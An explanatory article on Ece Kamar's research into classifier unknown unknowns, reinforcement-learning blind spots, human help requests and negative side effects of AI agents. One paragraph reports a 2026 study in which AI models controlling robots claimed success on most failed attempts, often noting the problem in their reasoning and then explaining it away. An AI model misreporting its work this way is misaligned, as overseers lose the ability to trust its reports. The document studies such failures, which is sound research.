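# Ece Kamar on blind spots, negative side effects and reliable AI agents

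## Ece Kamar's career and her early work on confident errors

Ece Kamar is a computer scientist from Turkey who studies how AI systems fail outside the laboratory and how people can help find and correct those failures. She has spent most of her career at Microsoft Research and has done nearly all of her work with collaborators.

Kamar earned her first degree at Sabanci University in Istanbul and her doctorate at Harvard in 2010, under Barbara Grosz, according to Harvard SEAS's *Alumni profile*. Her thesis, *Reasoning Effectively Under Uncertainty for Human-Computer Teamwork*, is about teams of people and computer agents, which are programs that choose actions to reach a goal. Members of such a team can't be certain what the others intend, so Kamar gave each agent a probabilistic model of the plans its teammates might be following and had it weigh the expected benefits and drawbacks of helping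 before it stepped in. In her experiments, this worked better than methods that use fixed axioms to decide when to help. She also applied the approach to ridesharing, where people have to cooperate but mostly pursue their own interests.

Kamar interned at Microsoft Research in 2007 and 2008 and joined it after her doctorate, as she told Microsoft Research (2018) in a podcast interview. She worked there on combining human and machine effort. She later became a deputy director of the research lab, and Microsoft also lists her as a technical adviser to Aether, its internal committee on AI and ethics. She then led the AI Frontiers lab. Microsoft Research set up the lab in October 2023, according to its *AI Frontiers* page, and the lab moved into Microsoft AI in September 2026.

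Some of her joint work falls outside the line of research described below. She sat on the study panel that wrote the 2016 report of AI100, a Stanford project. *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence* (Grosz and Stone, 2018) describes the project as a periodic assessment of AI and its effects on society, meant to run for a hundred years. She co-wrote *ToxiGen* (2022), a collection of more than 274,000 machine-generated sentences about 13 minority groups, for training and testing hate speech detectors. She also co-wrote *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), an early study of OpenAI's GPT-4. She did not co-write *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019), which proposed 18 design rules, though several of her Microsoft colleagues did.

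Her best-known opinion from the period before large language models appears in a winter 2017–18 interview with Halmi in *Role Models in AI*, a series by the education nonprofit AI4ALL. In the introduction, AI4ALL wrote that she thinks machines are unlikely ever to take over important tasks completely, because people and AI will complement each other. Kamar herself said the combination will be "more effective, efficient, and reliable than either is on their own", because machines do well on repetitive, well-defined tasks with plenty of data, while people have common sense and adapt to new settings. In the podcast she cited research from MIT and Harvard on diagnosing breast cancer from images, and said that pairing people with a machine cut human mistakes by 85%. That is good evidence for one task at one time, when the people and the machine made different mistakes, but it isn't enough to support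 a prediction about whether machines will ever take over important tasks completely.

### Why a model cannot list its own gaps

Much of Kamar's later research starts from the idea that every model of the open world is incomplete. The open world is the real setting in which people use a system, including features and events that its designers did not model. Designers choose which features a system considers and which examples it learns from, and they will leave out something that matters. Kamar told Microsoft Research that data collection "is not a real science" and gave the example of face recognition that fails on dark-skinned people because the training data contain too few of them.

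The system cannot detect a gap of this kind because it computes everything, including any estimate of its own reliability, from the same features and examples. A person who has other information often spots the error immediately.

That holds for engineers' beliefs about their own systems too. In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016) examined a program that captioned photographs in three stages: detecting objects and activities, composing candidate sentences, and ranking those sentences. They paid crowdworkers, people who do small tasks online, to correct the output of one stage at a time, then ran the remaining stages on the corrected output. The designers had expected the detector to be the component most worth improving. Correcting the detector's output improved the system by 18%, compared with 27% for the ranker and 3% for the sentence writer.

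Systems that act have the same problem as systems that label, as a robot vacuum cleaner trained by reinforcement learning (trial and reward) can show. The robot's *state* is its situation as its sensors present it, including its position, its battery charge and whether there is something on the carpet underneath. Its *policy* is the rule that gives an action for every state, such as switching on suction when there is something on the carpet. The *reward* is a number that scores what happens, such as one point for each patch cleaned, and training adjusts the policy until the total reward is high. If somebody drops an earring and the sensors can't distinguish it from a crumb, the state is the same, so the policy gives the same action and the robot receives a point. The owner can see the problem immediately. Kamar and her co-authors began by studying such "blind spots" in classifiers and later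 defined them formally for agents.

### Searching for unknown unknowns

A classifier assigns each input to a class and gives a confidence score between 0 and 1. Researchers call an input a known unknown if the classifier gets it wrong with low confidence, and an *unknown unknown* if it gets it wrong with high confidence. In *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2017), Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues presented what they believed was the first algorithm for finding unknown unknowns.

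Their example is a classifier for cats and dogs, trained on photographs in which all the dogs are black and all the cats are white or brown. Colour alone separates the two classes in these photographs, so the classifier may learn only colour. It would then label a white dog as a cat with high confidence. The usual way to limit the work of checking a classifier is to have a person review its least confident predictions first. That fails here because the white dogs would come near the end of the queue.

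So the method has to ask about confident answers, and it has to ask selectively. Lakkaraju and colleagues treat the classifier as a black box: they see its answers and scores, but neither its workings nor its training data. They pick a critical class *c*, one where a false positive is costly, and collect every input that the classifier put in that class with confidence above a threshold. An oracle, meaning a person or better-informed system that can judge the answer, will give the true label *o(x)* of an input *x*, but only for a limited number of queries. Each query has the value

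u(x) = 1[o(x) ≠ c] − γ · cost(x)

The first term is 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 otherwise. The second is the price of the label, weighted by γ. The aim is to maximize the sum over all queries.

This can only work under two assumptions, both stated in the paper. The errors must cluster in particular regions instead of falling at random, and the available features must distinguish those regions. If the features can't distinguish them, no algorithm would do better than blind search.

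The algorithm first groups the inputs. A standard pattern-mining program proposes many short descriptions, each a combination of conditions on features (for text, that certain words are present or absent). A description gets a lower penalty if the inputs it covers resemble each other in both their features and their confidence scores, and differ from the inputs in other groups. Shorter descriptions also get lower penalties, so that an engineer can read them. Finding the best set of descriptions that covers every input is computationally intractable, so the algorithm repeatedly picks the description that covers the most remaining inputs relative to its penalty.

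The second step divides the labelling budget among the groups. This is a *multi-armed bandit* problem, after a gambler facing a row of slot machines with unknown odds, who must split the coins between trying new machines and playing the one that has paid best. Here each group is a machine:

1. The algorithm draws one input from every group and asks the oracle about it.
2. From then on it gives each group a score, the average value of past queries there plus a bonus for uncertainty, which is larger for groups it has sampled little.
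3. It draws a random input from the group with the highest score, gets the label, updates the scores and repeats until the budget runs out.

Unlike a slot machine, a group can gradually run out of errors, because the algorithm never draws the same input twice. Old results then become misleading, so Lakkaraju and colleagues discount each one in proportion to how much the group has shrunk since. If a group had 40 unlabelled inputs at the time of a query and has 20 now, that result counts half as much. Standard bandit methods for changing odds need someone to set the discount by hand.

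They tested the method on four datasets, three of them with gaps that they had created on purpose:

| Dataset | Source of the errors | Critical class |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 sentences from film reviews | Training half lacks some kinds of negative sentence | Positive |
| 10,000 subjective or objective sentences about films | Same procedure | Objective |
| 50,000 Amazon reviews | Training on electronics, testing on books | Positive |
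| 25,000 photographs of cats and dogs | Training half has only black dogs and only cats that are not black | Cat |

The confidence threshold was 0.65, and the budget was 20% of the inputs above it. To test the grouping, Kamar and her coauthors used entropy to measure how unevenly the errors were spread across groups, with lower entropy meaning the errors were more concentrated. Entropy was 32–37% lower than for random groups of the same sizes, and also lower than for groups made by k-means, a common clustering method.

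They evaluated the search itself by cumulative regret, the gap between the value a method collects and the value an ideal strategy would have collected. When each method searched the same groups, their bandit had the lowest regret on three datasets, but a standard method with a well-chosen discount did slightly better on the Amazon reviews. The complete procedure beat random sampling, the least-confident-first rule and two rules that pick the inputs least like the training data, even though the last two need access to that data. In the photographs, the algorithm kept sampling from a group of white chihuahuas until none were left, and sampled less from the white cats, which the classifier mostly labeled correctly.

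The results show that the method works when its assumptions hold, and in three of the four datasets the researchers had created the gaps themselves. The oracle in the experiments was also never wrong. Checking a fifth of all confident answers is a lot of work, since a service that produces a million of them would need 200,000 human judgements.

### What should count as a discovery

The value function gives one point per error, whatever its kind. Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, objected that this rewards finding the same mistake over and over. A sixth near-copy of a known error earns as much as the first error of a new kind, and an error on a very unusual input earns as much as one on a very common type. Worse, the bandit tends to keep searching where it has already found errors. When they rebuilt the cat-and-dog experiment, this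 time with no black cats in the training set, the first five errors found by an ideal bandit strategy were mostly tabby cats near a cage.

Bansal and Weld's alternative scores the whole set of discoveries. Each input in the test set contributes the classifier's confidence in it, multiplied by its similarity to the nearest error found so far, so an error nearly identical to one already found adds almost nothing. A search designed for this measure scored between 24% and 46% higher than the bandit, depending on the dataset. That is perhaps unsurprising, since the bandit was designed for a different goal, as Bansal and Weld acknowledge. Their objection is still sound, and Lakkaraju and colleagues had partly conceded it in advance by suggesting, in their conclusion, an extension in which a type of error loses value once engineers have enough examples of it. Bansal and Weld thank Kamar, among others,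 for comments on their paper.

Maurer and Bennette (2018), in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, reran the comparison on 1,000 random samples from each of the same four datasets. The simple least-confident-first rule scored higher than Bansal and Weld's search did on their new measure. Maurer and Bennette explain that the measure gives credit for finding errors near confident answers, and those errors can themselves be low-confidence and easy to find.

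Maurer and Bennette also raised a more basic problem, which applies to the 2017 paper too. Even a classifier with accurate confidence scores will make some confident errors. If it gives 100 answers at 70% confidence, about 30 should be wrong. A search with a threshold as low as 0.65 can collect many such errors without finding a defect. Maurer and Bennette proposed dividing the number of errors found by the number the confidence scores predict, so that only a ratio above 1 would suggest overconfidence. By this measure, the bandit, Bansal and Weld's search, Maurer and Bennette's method and the least-confident-first rule performed about equally well on the two sets of film sentences. On the photographs, the median ratio for Maurer and Bennette's method was 1.6 times the bandit's.

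This seems the more serious objection, because an unknown number of the errors counted in 2017 were to be expected from the classifier's scores. It doesn't remove the white-dog problem, though, because the photograph classifier was overconfident in Maurer and Bennette's own tests, mostly at the high end of its scores.

All three methods search existing collections of inputs, so they miss any kind of failure absent from those collections. Later researchers gave people a larger role. In *Contradict the Machine*, Vandenhof and Law approximate a classifier's confident behaviour with simple rules, then show crowdworkers the rules and ask them for counterexamples. *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports* (2021) uses people's written descriptions of failures, which can cover cases found in neither the training data nor the test data.

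## Finding blind spots in reinforcement learning, 2018 to 2020

The algorithm in the 2017 search for unknown unknowns could sample a fixed collection of inputs in any order, but an agent's inputs depend on its earlier actions. Several actions may also be acceptable in the same situation, while a single bad one can be catastrophic. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) therefore introduced a new method instead of adapting the old one. Ramya Ramakrishnan, then a graduate student at MIT, wrote the paper with Julie Shah of MIT and with Kamar, Debadeepta Dey and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research.

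Kamar and her colleagues give the example of a driving simulator that contains no emergency vehicles. An agent can learn to steer, turn and stop well in it. But the agent's state doesn't distinguish an ambulance from any other large white vehicle, so the agent keeps driving when an ambulance approaches on a real road.

More practice in the simulator can't correct this because the agent sees two situations that need different actions as the same state. Changing the policy after feedback from real roads wouldn't help either, because the agent would then pull over for every large white vehicle or for none. Ramakrishnan and colleagues therefore left the policy unchanged and trained a second model to predict where the agent would go wrong, so that it can ask for help there.

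For the formal definition, let π_sim be the policy learned in the simulator. Let A(s, a) be an oracle's verdict on action *a* in real situation *s*, with 0 for acceptable and 1 for unacceptable. A simulator state s_sim is a blind spot if

A(s_real, π_sim(s_sim)) = 1 for at least one real situation s_real that maps to s_sim

One such situation is enough to make a state a blind spot, however rare it is. A state that includes one ambulance among a thousand vans is as much a blind spot as one that includes five hundred. The number of blind spots also depends on how strict the oracle is, because a stricter oracle accepts fewer actions.

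### What a label can prove

The oracle judges real situations, but the agent can only record each verdict under the state it perceives. Ramakrishnan and colleagues call the resulting confusion *state representation noise*. Suppose that one in ten of the real situations behind a state is dangerous. Ten independent random checks will all miss the danger with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If exactly one check finds it, the state has nine acceptable labels and one unacceptable label. A majority vote would then label the state safe, even though one reliable unacceptable label proves that it is a blind spot. No number of acceptable labels can prove that a state is safe. MIT CSAIL's *Identifying artificial intelligence “blind spots”*, an article about the research, warns of the same nine-out-of-ten case.

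*Action mismatch noise* causes false alarms when the agent watches an expert and compares the expert's action with the one it would have taken. If the expert brakes where the agent would have changed lanes, both choices may be fine, but the agent still records the difference as a possible error.

The researchers compared five kinds of feedback:

| Feedback | Who or what selects the situations | What the label records |
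|---|---|---|
| Random checks | Chance | The oracle's verdict on the agent's action |
| Random comparisons | Chance | Whether the oracle would act differently |
| Demonstrations | The oracle, by doing the task | Whether the oracle acted differently |
| Reviewed demonstrations | The oracle, by doing the task | The same, plus a verdict on each difference |
| Corrections | The agent, by doing the task under supervision | Whether the oracle stepped in |

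State representation noise affects all five kinds of feedback. Random comparisons and unreviewed demonstrations also have action mismatch noise. The two random kinds serve mainly as baselines, because in practice nobody would give feedback on randomly chosen moments of driving.

### From labels to a request for help

The method turns these labels into requests for help in four steps.

1. The Dawid-Skene algorithm, which crowdsourcing researchers use to reconcile unreliable labels, estimates whether each visited state is a blind spot. It starts from the average of the state's labels. From these first guesses it estimates what share of all states are blind spots and how often each type of state receives each label. It uses those estimates to revise its guesses, and repeats until they settle.
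2. A random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, learns to predict blind spots from the features the agent can see. Blind spots are rare, so a classifier could be right most of the time by calling everything safe. To prevent this, the researchers oversample the blind spots until the two classes balance.
3. Oversampling distorts the predicted probabilities. The researchers therefore hold back 30% of the data and choose the threshold at which the predicted share of blind spots matches the share from step 1.
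4. While doing the task, the agent asks the oracle what to do whenever the prediction passes the threshold. Otherwise it follows its old policy.

For feedback without action mismatch noise, the researchers build in the assumption that safe states never receive unacceptable labels. The algorithm still has to estimate whether a state with only acceptable labels is a blind spot. Suppose it estimates that 20% of states are blind spots and that each label on a blind spot has a 10% chance of being unacceptable. A state with ten acceptable labels still has about an 8% chance of being a blind spot.

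The second step relies on the 2017 work's assumption that errors correlate with features the system can see. For example, an agent without an ambulance detector may still see a vehicle's size or colour.

### Results in two games

Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested the method in modified versions of two video games. In Catcher, the agent moves a paddle under falling fruit. In the "real" version, some fruit on the right half of the screen is bad. The agent should move away from bad fruit and loses 100 points if it is directly underneath, but it can't see which fruit is bad. In FlappyBird, the agent steers a bird between pipes and learns in training to fly high before swooping down. The real version has copper pipes that the agent can't distinguish from steel ones, and it loses 100 points for flying high near a copper pipe.

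The oracle was also a program, trained on the real version of each game. A strict oracle accepted only the best action, while a lenient one rejected only the worst 5% of possible mistakes in Catcher and the worst 30% in FlappyBird.

The researchers scored predictions by F1, which combines precision (the share of predicted blind spots that are real) and recall (the share of real blind spots that are predicted) and has a maximum of 1. In Catcher with a lenient oracle, F1 on states seen during feedback was 0.825 for random checks, 0.636 for corrections, 0.209 for demonstrations and 0.084 for reviewed demonstrations. With a strict oracle, corrections and both kinds of demonstration all scored about 0.48, while random checks scored 0.996. Corrections clearly outperformed demonstrations only when the oracle tolerated harmless differences, as a human supervisor probably would.

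In FlappyBird, they measured how well the agent played when it could ask for help:

| Agent | Reward, strict oracle | Time spent asking | Reward, lenient oracle | Time spent asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always asks | 12.7 | 100% | 12.7 | 100% |
| Never asks | −318.8 | 0% | −316.2 | 0% |
| Corrections | −147.2 | 21% | −125.4 | 14% |
| Demonstrations | −197.8 | 20% | −186.5 | 23% |
| Reviewed demonstrations | −151.2 | 25% | −373.5 | 5% |

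With a lenient oracle, corrections closed about 58% of the gap in score between never asking and always asking, while using 14% of the questions. That saves a lot of human effort, but the behaviour still isn't safe, since a score of −125 is worse than the penalty for one step in the danger zone. The threshold gives equal weight to an unnecessary question and a missed danger, and the researchers note that lowering it would increase both the reward and the number of questions.

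Reviewed demonstrations did worse than never asking at all, even though they give the agent strictly more information than unreviewed ones.

### Why expert demonstrations hide the agent's errors

Experts avoid trouble, so their demonstrations may not show how to handle it. In Catcher, an expert starts moving away from bad fruit early, and the demonstrations therefore contain few or no moments when the paddle is close to it. When the agent acts on its own, it moves towards all fruit and ends up close to the bad fruit too.

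Without a review, action mismatch noise accidentally gives the agent some protection. The agent records every early difference from the expert as a possible blind spot, so it asks for help while the fruit is still far away and is told to move away. If a lenient reviewer truthfully says that these early differences are acceptable, the agent stops asking at a distance, moves closer and reaches positions for which it has no data. In FlappyBird, the expert flies low in the opening moments, but the reviewer accepts the agent's differences there, and the agent goes on to fly high.

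The problem applies to imitation learning in general. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics methods, explains that one early mistake can take a robot into a state that no demonstration covered, where its next action is likely to be worse. If a learned policy errs with probability ε in the states an expert visits, its performance over T steps can fall short of the expert's by an amount proportional to T²ε, so doubling the length of the task could quadruple the shortfall.

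Corrections avoid this problem because the agent's own policy selects the situations. However, they require constant supervision, and because the supervisor steps in before the agent reaches the most dangerous states, the agent collects no labels there. If it later starts a task near one of those states, its blind-spot model has no relevant data to use.

In *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer*, Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2020) filled this gap by predicting where the agent would go. They used the correction data to estimate which state follows each state and action, then copied every "unacceptable" label a few steps forward along the agent's likely path. In Catcher, this worked about as well as letting the agent continue through dangerous states uncorrected, which would be unsafe outside a game. Rewards in FlappyBird also moved closer to those of an agent that always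 asks for help. The method may mark some safe states as dangerous, which the researchers accepted in exchange for a more cautious agent.

They also combined the two kinds of feedback. Adding corrections to an initial 250 demonstration labels in Catcher and 1,000 in FlappyBird produced better rewards than the demonstrations alone. This would suit a developer who already has recordings of experts but can arrange only a short period of supervision.

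### Imperfect experts and imperfect agents

The 2018 experiments assumed that the demonstrator always chose the best action and that the agent had learned the simulator perfectly. In the 2020 paper, Ramakrishnan and colleagues relaxed both assumptions. They ran Catcher with 50,000 labels and a demonstrator that picked at random among acceptable actions, an agent with too little training, or both:

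| Demonstrator | Agent's training | Accuracy of label aggregation | Reward | Time spent asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Optimal | 48% | 44.9 | 29% |
| Imperfect | Optimal | 93% | −9.7 | 15% |
| Optimal | Imperfect | 39% | 53.9 | 51% |
| Imperfect | Imperfect | 94% | 17.7 | 9% |

An imperfect demonstrator made blind spots much easier to identify. With a perfect demonstrator, some safe states had no mismatches and others had several, and Dawid-Skene grouped those with several with the blind spots. The imperfect demonstrator's random variation spread mismatches more evenly across the safe states, which made the higher rate in blind spots easier to distinguish.

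The reward still fell, because the algorithm now underestimated how common blind spots were. This raised the threshold, so the agent asked for help too rarely. The researchers got better results by splitting the labels. They used a third, from optimal demonstrations, to estimate how common blind spots were, and the rest, from imperfect demonstrations, to locate them.

They write in their abstract that relaxing the two assumptions helped their models perform better. This is true for label aggregation. But with both assumptions relaxed, the reward was 17.7, compared with 44.9 in the original set-up, although the agent also asked much less often. Even the "imperfect" demonstrator was a generous choice, because it never took an unacceptable action.

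### When the person has blind spots too

A year earlier, in *Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World*, Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2019) dropped the assumption that the human helper is reliable. Besmira Nushi of Microsoft joined the original five authors. In their driving example, the agent has practised among cars and trucks but never encountered an ambulance, while the person knows how to respond to ambulances but is uncomfortable driving near trucks. A real road has both, so the system must decide who should drive at each moment.

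Here the agent's sensors can detect an ambulance, but the agent has learned to ignore it because ambulances never mattered in the simulator. The method first looks for such neglected features by training a simple model to predict the person's actions from demonstrations. It keeps the features this model uses, except those that add nothing to the features the agent already uses.

The method then labels blind spots for both the human and the agent. In the simulator, where the agent's policy is optimal, a state counts as a human blind spot if the person's predicted action is much worse than the agent's. In the demonstrations, a disagreement counts as an agent blind spot if one of the neglected features is present, such as a nearby ambulance. Otherwise, the method treats it as a human mistake.

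The simulator and the demonstrations each show only part of the real world, so the researchers also estimate how often each party will fail there. Let α_h, α_a and α_n be the shares of real situations in which the person has a blind spot, the agent has one, and neither does. Then

α_h / (α_h + α_n) = share of human blind spots in the simulator

α_a / (α_a + α_n) = share of agent blind spots in the demonstrations

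and the three shares add up to 1. If both measured shares are 20%, for example, the person and the agent each have blind spots in one sixth of real situations, and either can act safely in the remaining two thirds. Two random forests then predict the blind spots, one for each party, and the agent acts unless its own predicted risk is higher than the person's.

In new versions of Catcher and a three-lane driving game, this hand-off earned far more reward than the agent or the simulated person acting alone. It nearly matched an ideal hand-off policy trained in the real version of the game. Trees in the driving game were green in the simulator and red in the real version. Without the search for neglected features, the system took red trees as a sign of danger and always gave the person control. When the researchers added random human errors, the learned hand-off beat the "ideal" one, which had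 trained with a person who made none.

But the design guaranteed that the agent and the person would have different weaknesses. In Catcher, the agent failed on large blue fruit and the person on small red fruit. The equations don't cover situations in which both fail, as the authors acknowledge. The experiment shows how to use complementary abilities where they exist, but it can't support Kamar's broader view, from her AI4ALL interview, that people and AI will continue to have them.

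### Beyond toy games and simulated people

None of the three papers tested the method with real people. In 2020, Ramakrishnan and colleagues expected that people would provide fewer labels, make other kinds of errors and correct the agent late, so the agent might attribute a correction to the wrong action. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) add that a person may find it hard to tell exactly when an agent needs help, because the person and the agent represent the situation differently.

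The games were also very small. A state in the 2018 version of Catcher consists of three numbers, so the same state comes up repeatedly and receives several labels. Two camera images of a road are almost never identical, so the aggregation step would have only one label per state. The 2020 paper suggests grouping similar images first, but its experiments don't test this.

Later evidence supports the preference for corrections. Anand and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, cite the 2020 paper and include its comparison of demonstrated actions with the agent's own as one of their feedback formats. When they taught agents to avoid side effects in three simulated tasks, corrections again worked with less feedback. Demonstrations were more useful when combined with corrections, although the best order differed between tasks. Most of the feedback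 was also simulated.

Danesh and colleagues tested a harder version of the decision to ask for help. Their agent never interacts with the expert during training, and at each step of an unfamiliar task it must decide whether it or the expert should be in control. They compared 23 methods in 19 environments with simulated experts. No method was consistently best, and all fell well short of the best possible policy. The labels from the real environment that Ramakrishnan's agents received were therefore a considerable advantage. Help also isn't always useful. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) describes a navigating robot that learns to predict whether a request will improve its progress, which depends partly on the operator's expertise.

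Some failures can be detected without a person. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) describes an alarm that monitors activity inside a robot's neural network. On three sets of tasks, it typically went off 17 to 28 steps after a failure began, compared with 49 to 148 steps for a rule that triggers when an attempt has lasted unusually long. Such an alarm works only if the failure affects what the robot senses, so it probably wouldn't go off in the ambulance case, where everything looks normal to the agent.

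AI models may fail to report an error even when the evidence is visible. *LEAF* (2026) tests robots controlled by general-purpose AI models. In two tasks with subtle visual failures, the models reported success on 85% of failed attempts. In 69% of the false reports by GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5, the model wrote in its reasoning log that something had gone wrong and then explained it away. The robots recovered more often after feedback that named the hidden cause. The labels in the blind-spot papers provide less information, because they mark an action as unacceptable without giving the reason.

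## Side effects and human correction, 2019 to 2022

The agents in the blind-spot papers made mistakes in their own tasks, but an agent can also do its task well and damage something else in the process. Kamar studied this second problem with Sandhya Saisubramanian and Shlomo Zilberstein of the University of Massachusetts Amherst. Their survey, *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, first appeared online in August 2020 and was published in *AI Magazine* in 2022.

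They define negative side effects as undesired effects that an agent's actions have, in addition to the intended ones, when it operates in the open world. Their standard example is a robot that has to push a box across a room as quickly as possible. Its model contains everything it needs to find the fastest route but nothing about rugs, so it pushes the box over a rug and leaves dirt behind. The researchers created Oregon State University's *Negative Side Effects*, a public collection of real cases, partly to move the field beyond tests in simple grid worlds.

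### Which side effects call for which remedy

Saisubramanian (2021), in *Challenges and Directions in Avoiding Negative Side Effects*, a talk, lists the seven properties that the group uses to classify side effects:

| Property | What it describes |
|---|---|
| Severity | How much harm the side effect does, from a nuisance to a threat to safety |
| Reversibility | Whether the agent can undo it |
| Avoidability | Whether the agent can do its task without causing it |
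| Frequency | How often it happens |
| Stochasticity | Whether it always follows the action or only sometimes |
| Observability | Whether the agent can observe all of it, part of it or none |
| Exclusivity | Whether it stops the agent from finishing its task |

Whether a side effect is avoidable matters most in choosing a remedy. If the rug covers part of the floor, the robot can go around it. If it covers the whole floor, the robot can't deliver the box without some damage, so it can only keep the damage small. Severity decides whether the agent can stay in use while it learns. Most owners would put up with a dirty rug for a week, but a car that injures people has to come off the road. Irreversible effects limit learning by trial and error, since a robot can move a chair back but can't mend a vase. If the agent can't observe the damage, someone has to point it out.

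The survey also argues that an agent can cause side effects even when its goals are right. In its example, self-driving cars being tested in Boston had trouble with seagulls standing in the road. The cars had the right goals, to reach the destination and hit nothing, but lacked knowledge of how the local birds behave.

This claim is right about the seagulls but wrong about the group's own standard example. A car that knew the gulls would move if it crept forward could get past them without any change to its goals. But a robot that knew it was dirtying the rug would still take the shortest route, because its reward depends only on time. Somebody would have to add a penalty for dirt, and that changes the goal, unless "goal" means what the designers had in mind rather than what they wrote down. The seagulls are also an unusual side effect, since a car that can't get past them is failing at its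 task.

### What each remedy must know

Researchers have proposed several families of remedy, which differ in how much the agent or its designers must know in advance:

| Remedy | How it works | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Model and policy update | The agent learns a better reward, or an extra penalty, and replans | Evidence of what people wanted, and features that predict the damage |
| Constrained optimization | The agent plans without altering features that people may care about | A list of those features |
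| Deviation from a baseline | The agent pays a penalty for moving the world away from a reference state | The reference state, a measure of distance and a model of how the world changes |
| Auxiliary objectives | The agent pays a penalty for changing its ability to pursue other goals, or earns a reward for preserving it | A set of other goals or future tasks, and a model of how actions affect them |
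| Human-agent collaboration | A person changes the environment so that the agent does less damage | A person who can predict the agent's behaviour and control its surroundings |

Each approach has costs even when its requirements are met. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, point out that rewriting the reward of a deployed system means testing the whole system again. A constrained method by Zhang, Durfee and Singh first looks for a plan that leaves every doubtful feature untouched. If there is no such plan, it asks a person about specific features. A later version stops work if the side effect is unavoidable. Penalties for deviating from a baseline can also discourage good side effects, because any change counts as a deviation.

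A more basic difficulty arises when the agent can't represent what it damages. If the robot's state contains nothing about rugs, its designers can't write a constraint that protects the rug. A clean rug and a dirty rug are the same state, so the distance from the baseline is zero, and dirtying the rug doesn't affect any other goal the agent can express. The agent receives feedback as contradictory labels on a single state, the same kind of noise that made ambulances hard to detect among the vans. A robot that records its position might learn to avoid one part of the room, but this would stop working if somebody moved the rug.

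### Spending a little time to do less damage

Their own method is a model and policy update that leaves the original reward alone. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2020), in *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects*, treat the task and the side effects as two separate objectives, with the task first. The paper won a distinguished paper award at IJCAI, a major AI conference. The user sets the *slack* δ, the largest loss of task performance allowed in order to reduce side effects. Among the policies within that limit, the agent looks for the one with the lowest side-effect penalty:

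minimize N(π) subject to V* − V(π) ≤ δ

Here V(π) is the expected reward of policy π on the task, V* is the highest possible expected reward, and N(π) is the expected penalty for side effects.

Suppose the fastest drive to work takes 20 minutes and the user allows 3 minutes of slack. The road has two puddles near pedestrians and a long puddle with nobody nearby. As in the paper's driving experiment, a splash incurs 10 penalty points if it hits a pedestrian and 5 if it doesn't. Slowing down adds 1 minute at each puddle near pedestrians and 2 minutes at the long one.

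| Plan | Time | Penalty | Within the slack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never slow down | 20 min | 25 | Yes |
| Slow down for pedestrians only | 22 min | 5 | Yes |
| Slow down for one pedestrian and the long puddle | 23 min | 10 | Yes |
| Slow down at every puddle | 24 min | 0 | No |

The agent slows down only for the pedestrians. Nobody has to decide how many minutes a splash is worth, as they would if the agent combined time and penalty into one score. But the agent will use any slack for even a tiny improvement. If a 23-minute plan had a penalty of 4.9, the agent would take the extra minute to reduce the penalty by 0.1.

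The planner applies the limit to each action instead of comparing whole routes. In every state, it rules out actions that are worse for the task than the best one by more than (1 − γ)δ, where the discount factor γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With the paper's γ of 0.95 and a slack δ of 3 minutes, one action can lose at most 9 seconds. This rule guarantees that the total discounted loss stays within 3 minutes, but it is stricter than the definition because it also excludes a plan that loses a full minute in one action and nothing afterwards.

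The agent can also calculate how much slack it needs to avoid side effects completely. It finds the best plan for the task, then disables every action with a side effect and plans again. The slack is the difference in value between the two plans, which is 4 minutes in the example. If no plan remains, the side effects are unavoidable and the user has to choose the slack.

The agent doesn't initially know the penalties that all of this depends on, so it collects feedback from an oracle or explores by itself, ideally in a simulator. It then trains a random forest to predict each action's penalty from the features it can observe, and replans.

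### Results on small grids

The researchers compared several kinds of feedback on 15-by-15 grids, one with a box and different floor surfaces and one with puddles and pedestrians. Asking about random actions and receiving the exact penalty greatly reduced side effects after 500 answers. So did strict approval, where the oracle rejects every action that has a side effect. Lenient approval did worse because it let mild side effects through. Corrections needed few examples, but even many demonstrations didn't always help, for the reasons the blind-spot experiments had already shown.

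Avoiding all side effects usually required slack of no more than 15% of the task's expected cost. This is encouraging, although the figure depends on how the researchers laid out the grids. They also compared their method with a baseline-deviation penalty, which performed poorly with learned penalties but sometimes came close to the ideal agent with perfect ones. They had to modify that method to run it in their setting, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well it works in the setting it was designed for.

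In the 2022 paper, Saisubramanian and colleagues removed the features that predict the damage. The box robot's penalty model no longer included floor type, and the car's model no longer included puddles or pedestrians. Learning from feedback then worked less well, as the argument about rugs implies.

For such cases, the paper proposes *environment shaping*, in which a helper watches sample routes and changes the surroundings. The helper picks the change with the largest value of

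reduction in side-effect penalty − cost of the change

and keeps it only if the agent can still do its task within the slack. In a test with 24 possible changes, such as covering the rug with a protective sheet or moving a vase to a corner, the simulated helper needed at most five sample routes to find a change that eliminated the side effects without slowing the robot down. Feedback failed in the same test. Shaping can even remove side effects that the agent could never have avoided by itself, but it only works for people who control the space, and a permanent change may interfere with other tasks or other robots.

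Saisubramanian reported a survey about two products, a robot vacuum that sprays water on the wall and a self-driving car that gives a bumpy ride, with 183 valid responses for each. People were generally willing to tolerate mild or moderate side effects, give feedback, and accept somewhat worse performance, such as a longer route. The questions were hypothetical, though, and people may be less patient with a machine they use every day.

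Kamar and her coauthors acknowledge that the method doesn't suit safety-critical harm. In the drive-to-work example, if the only way to avoid hitting someone took 24 minutes, an agent with 3 minutes of slack would reject it, however large the penalty. To prevent that kind of harm, the agent would have to put safety first and optimize its task only among the safe policies. The method also relies on people to respond immediately and accurately. Kamar and her coauthors leave human error to future work.

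### Side effects of language-model agents

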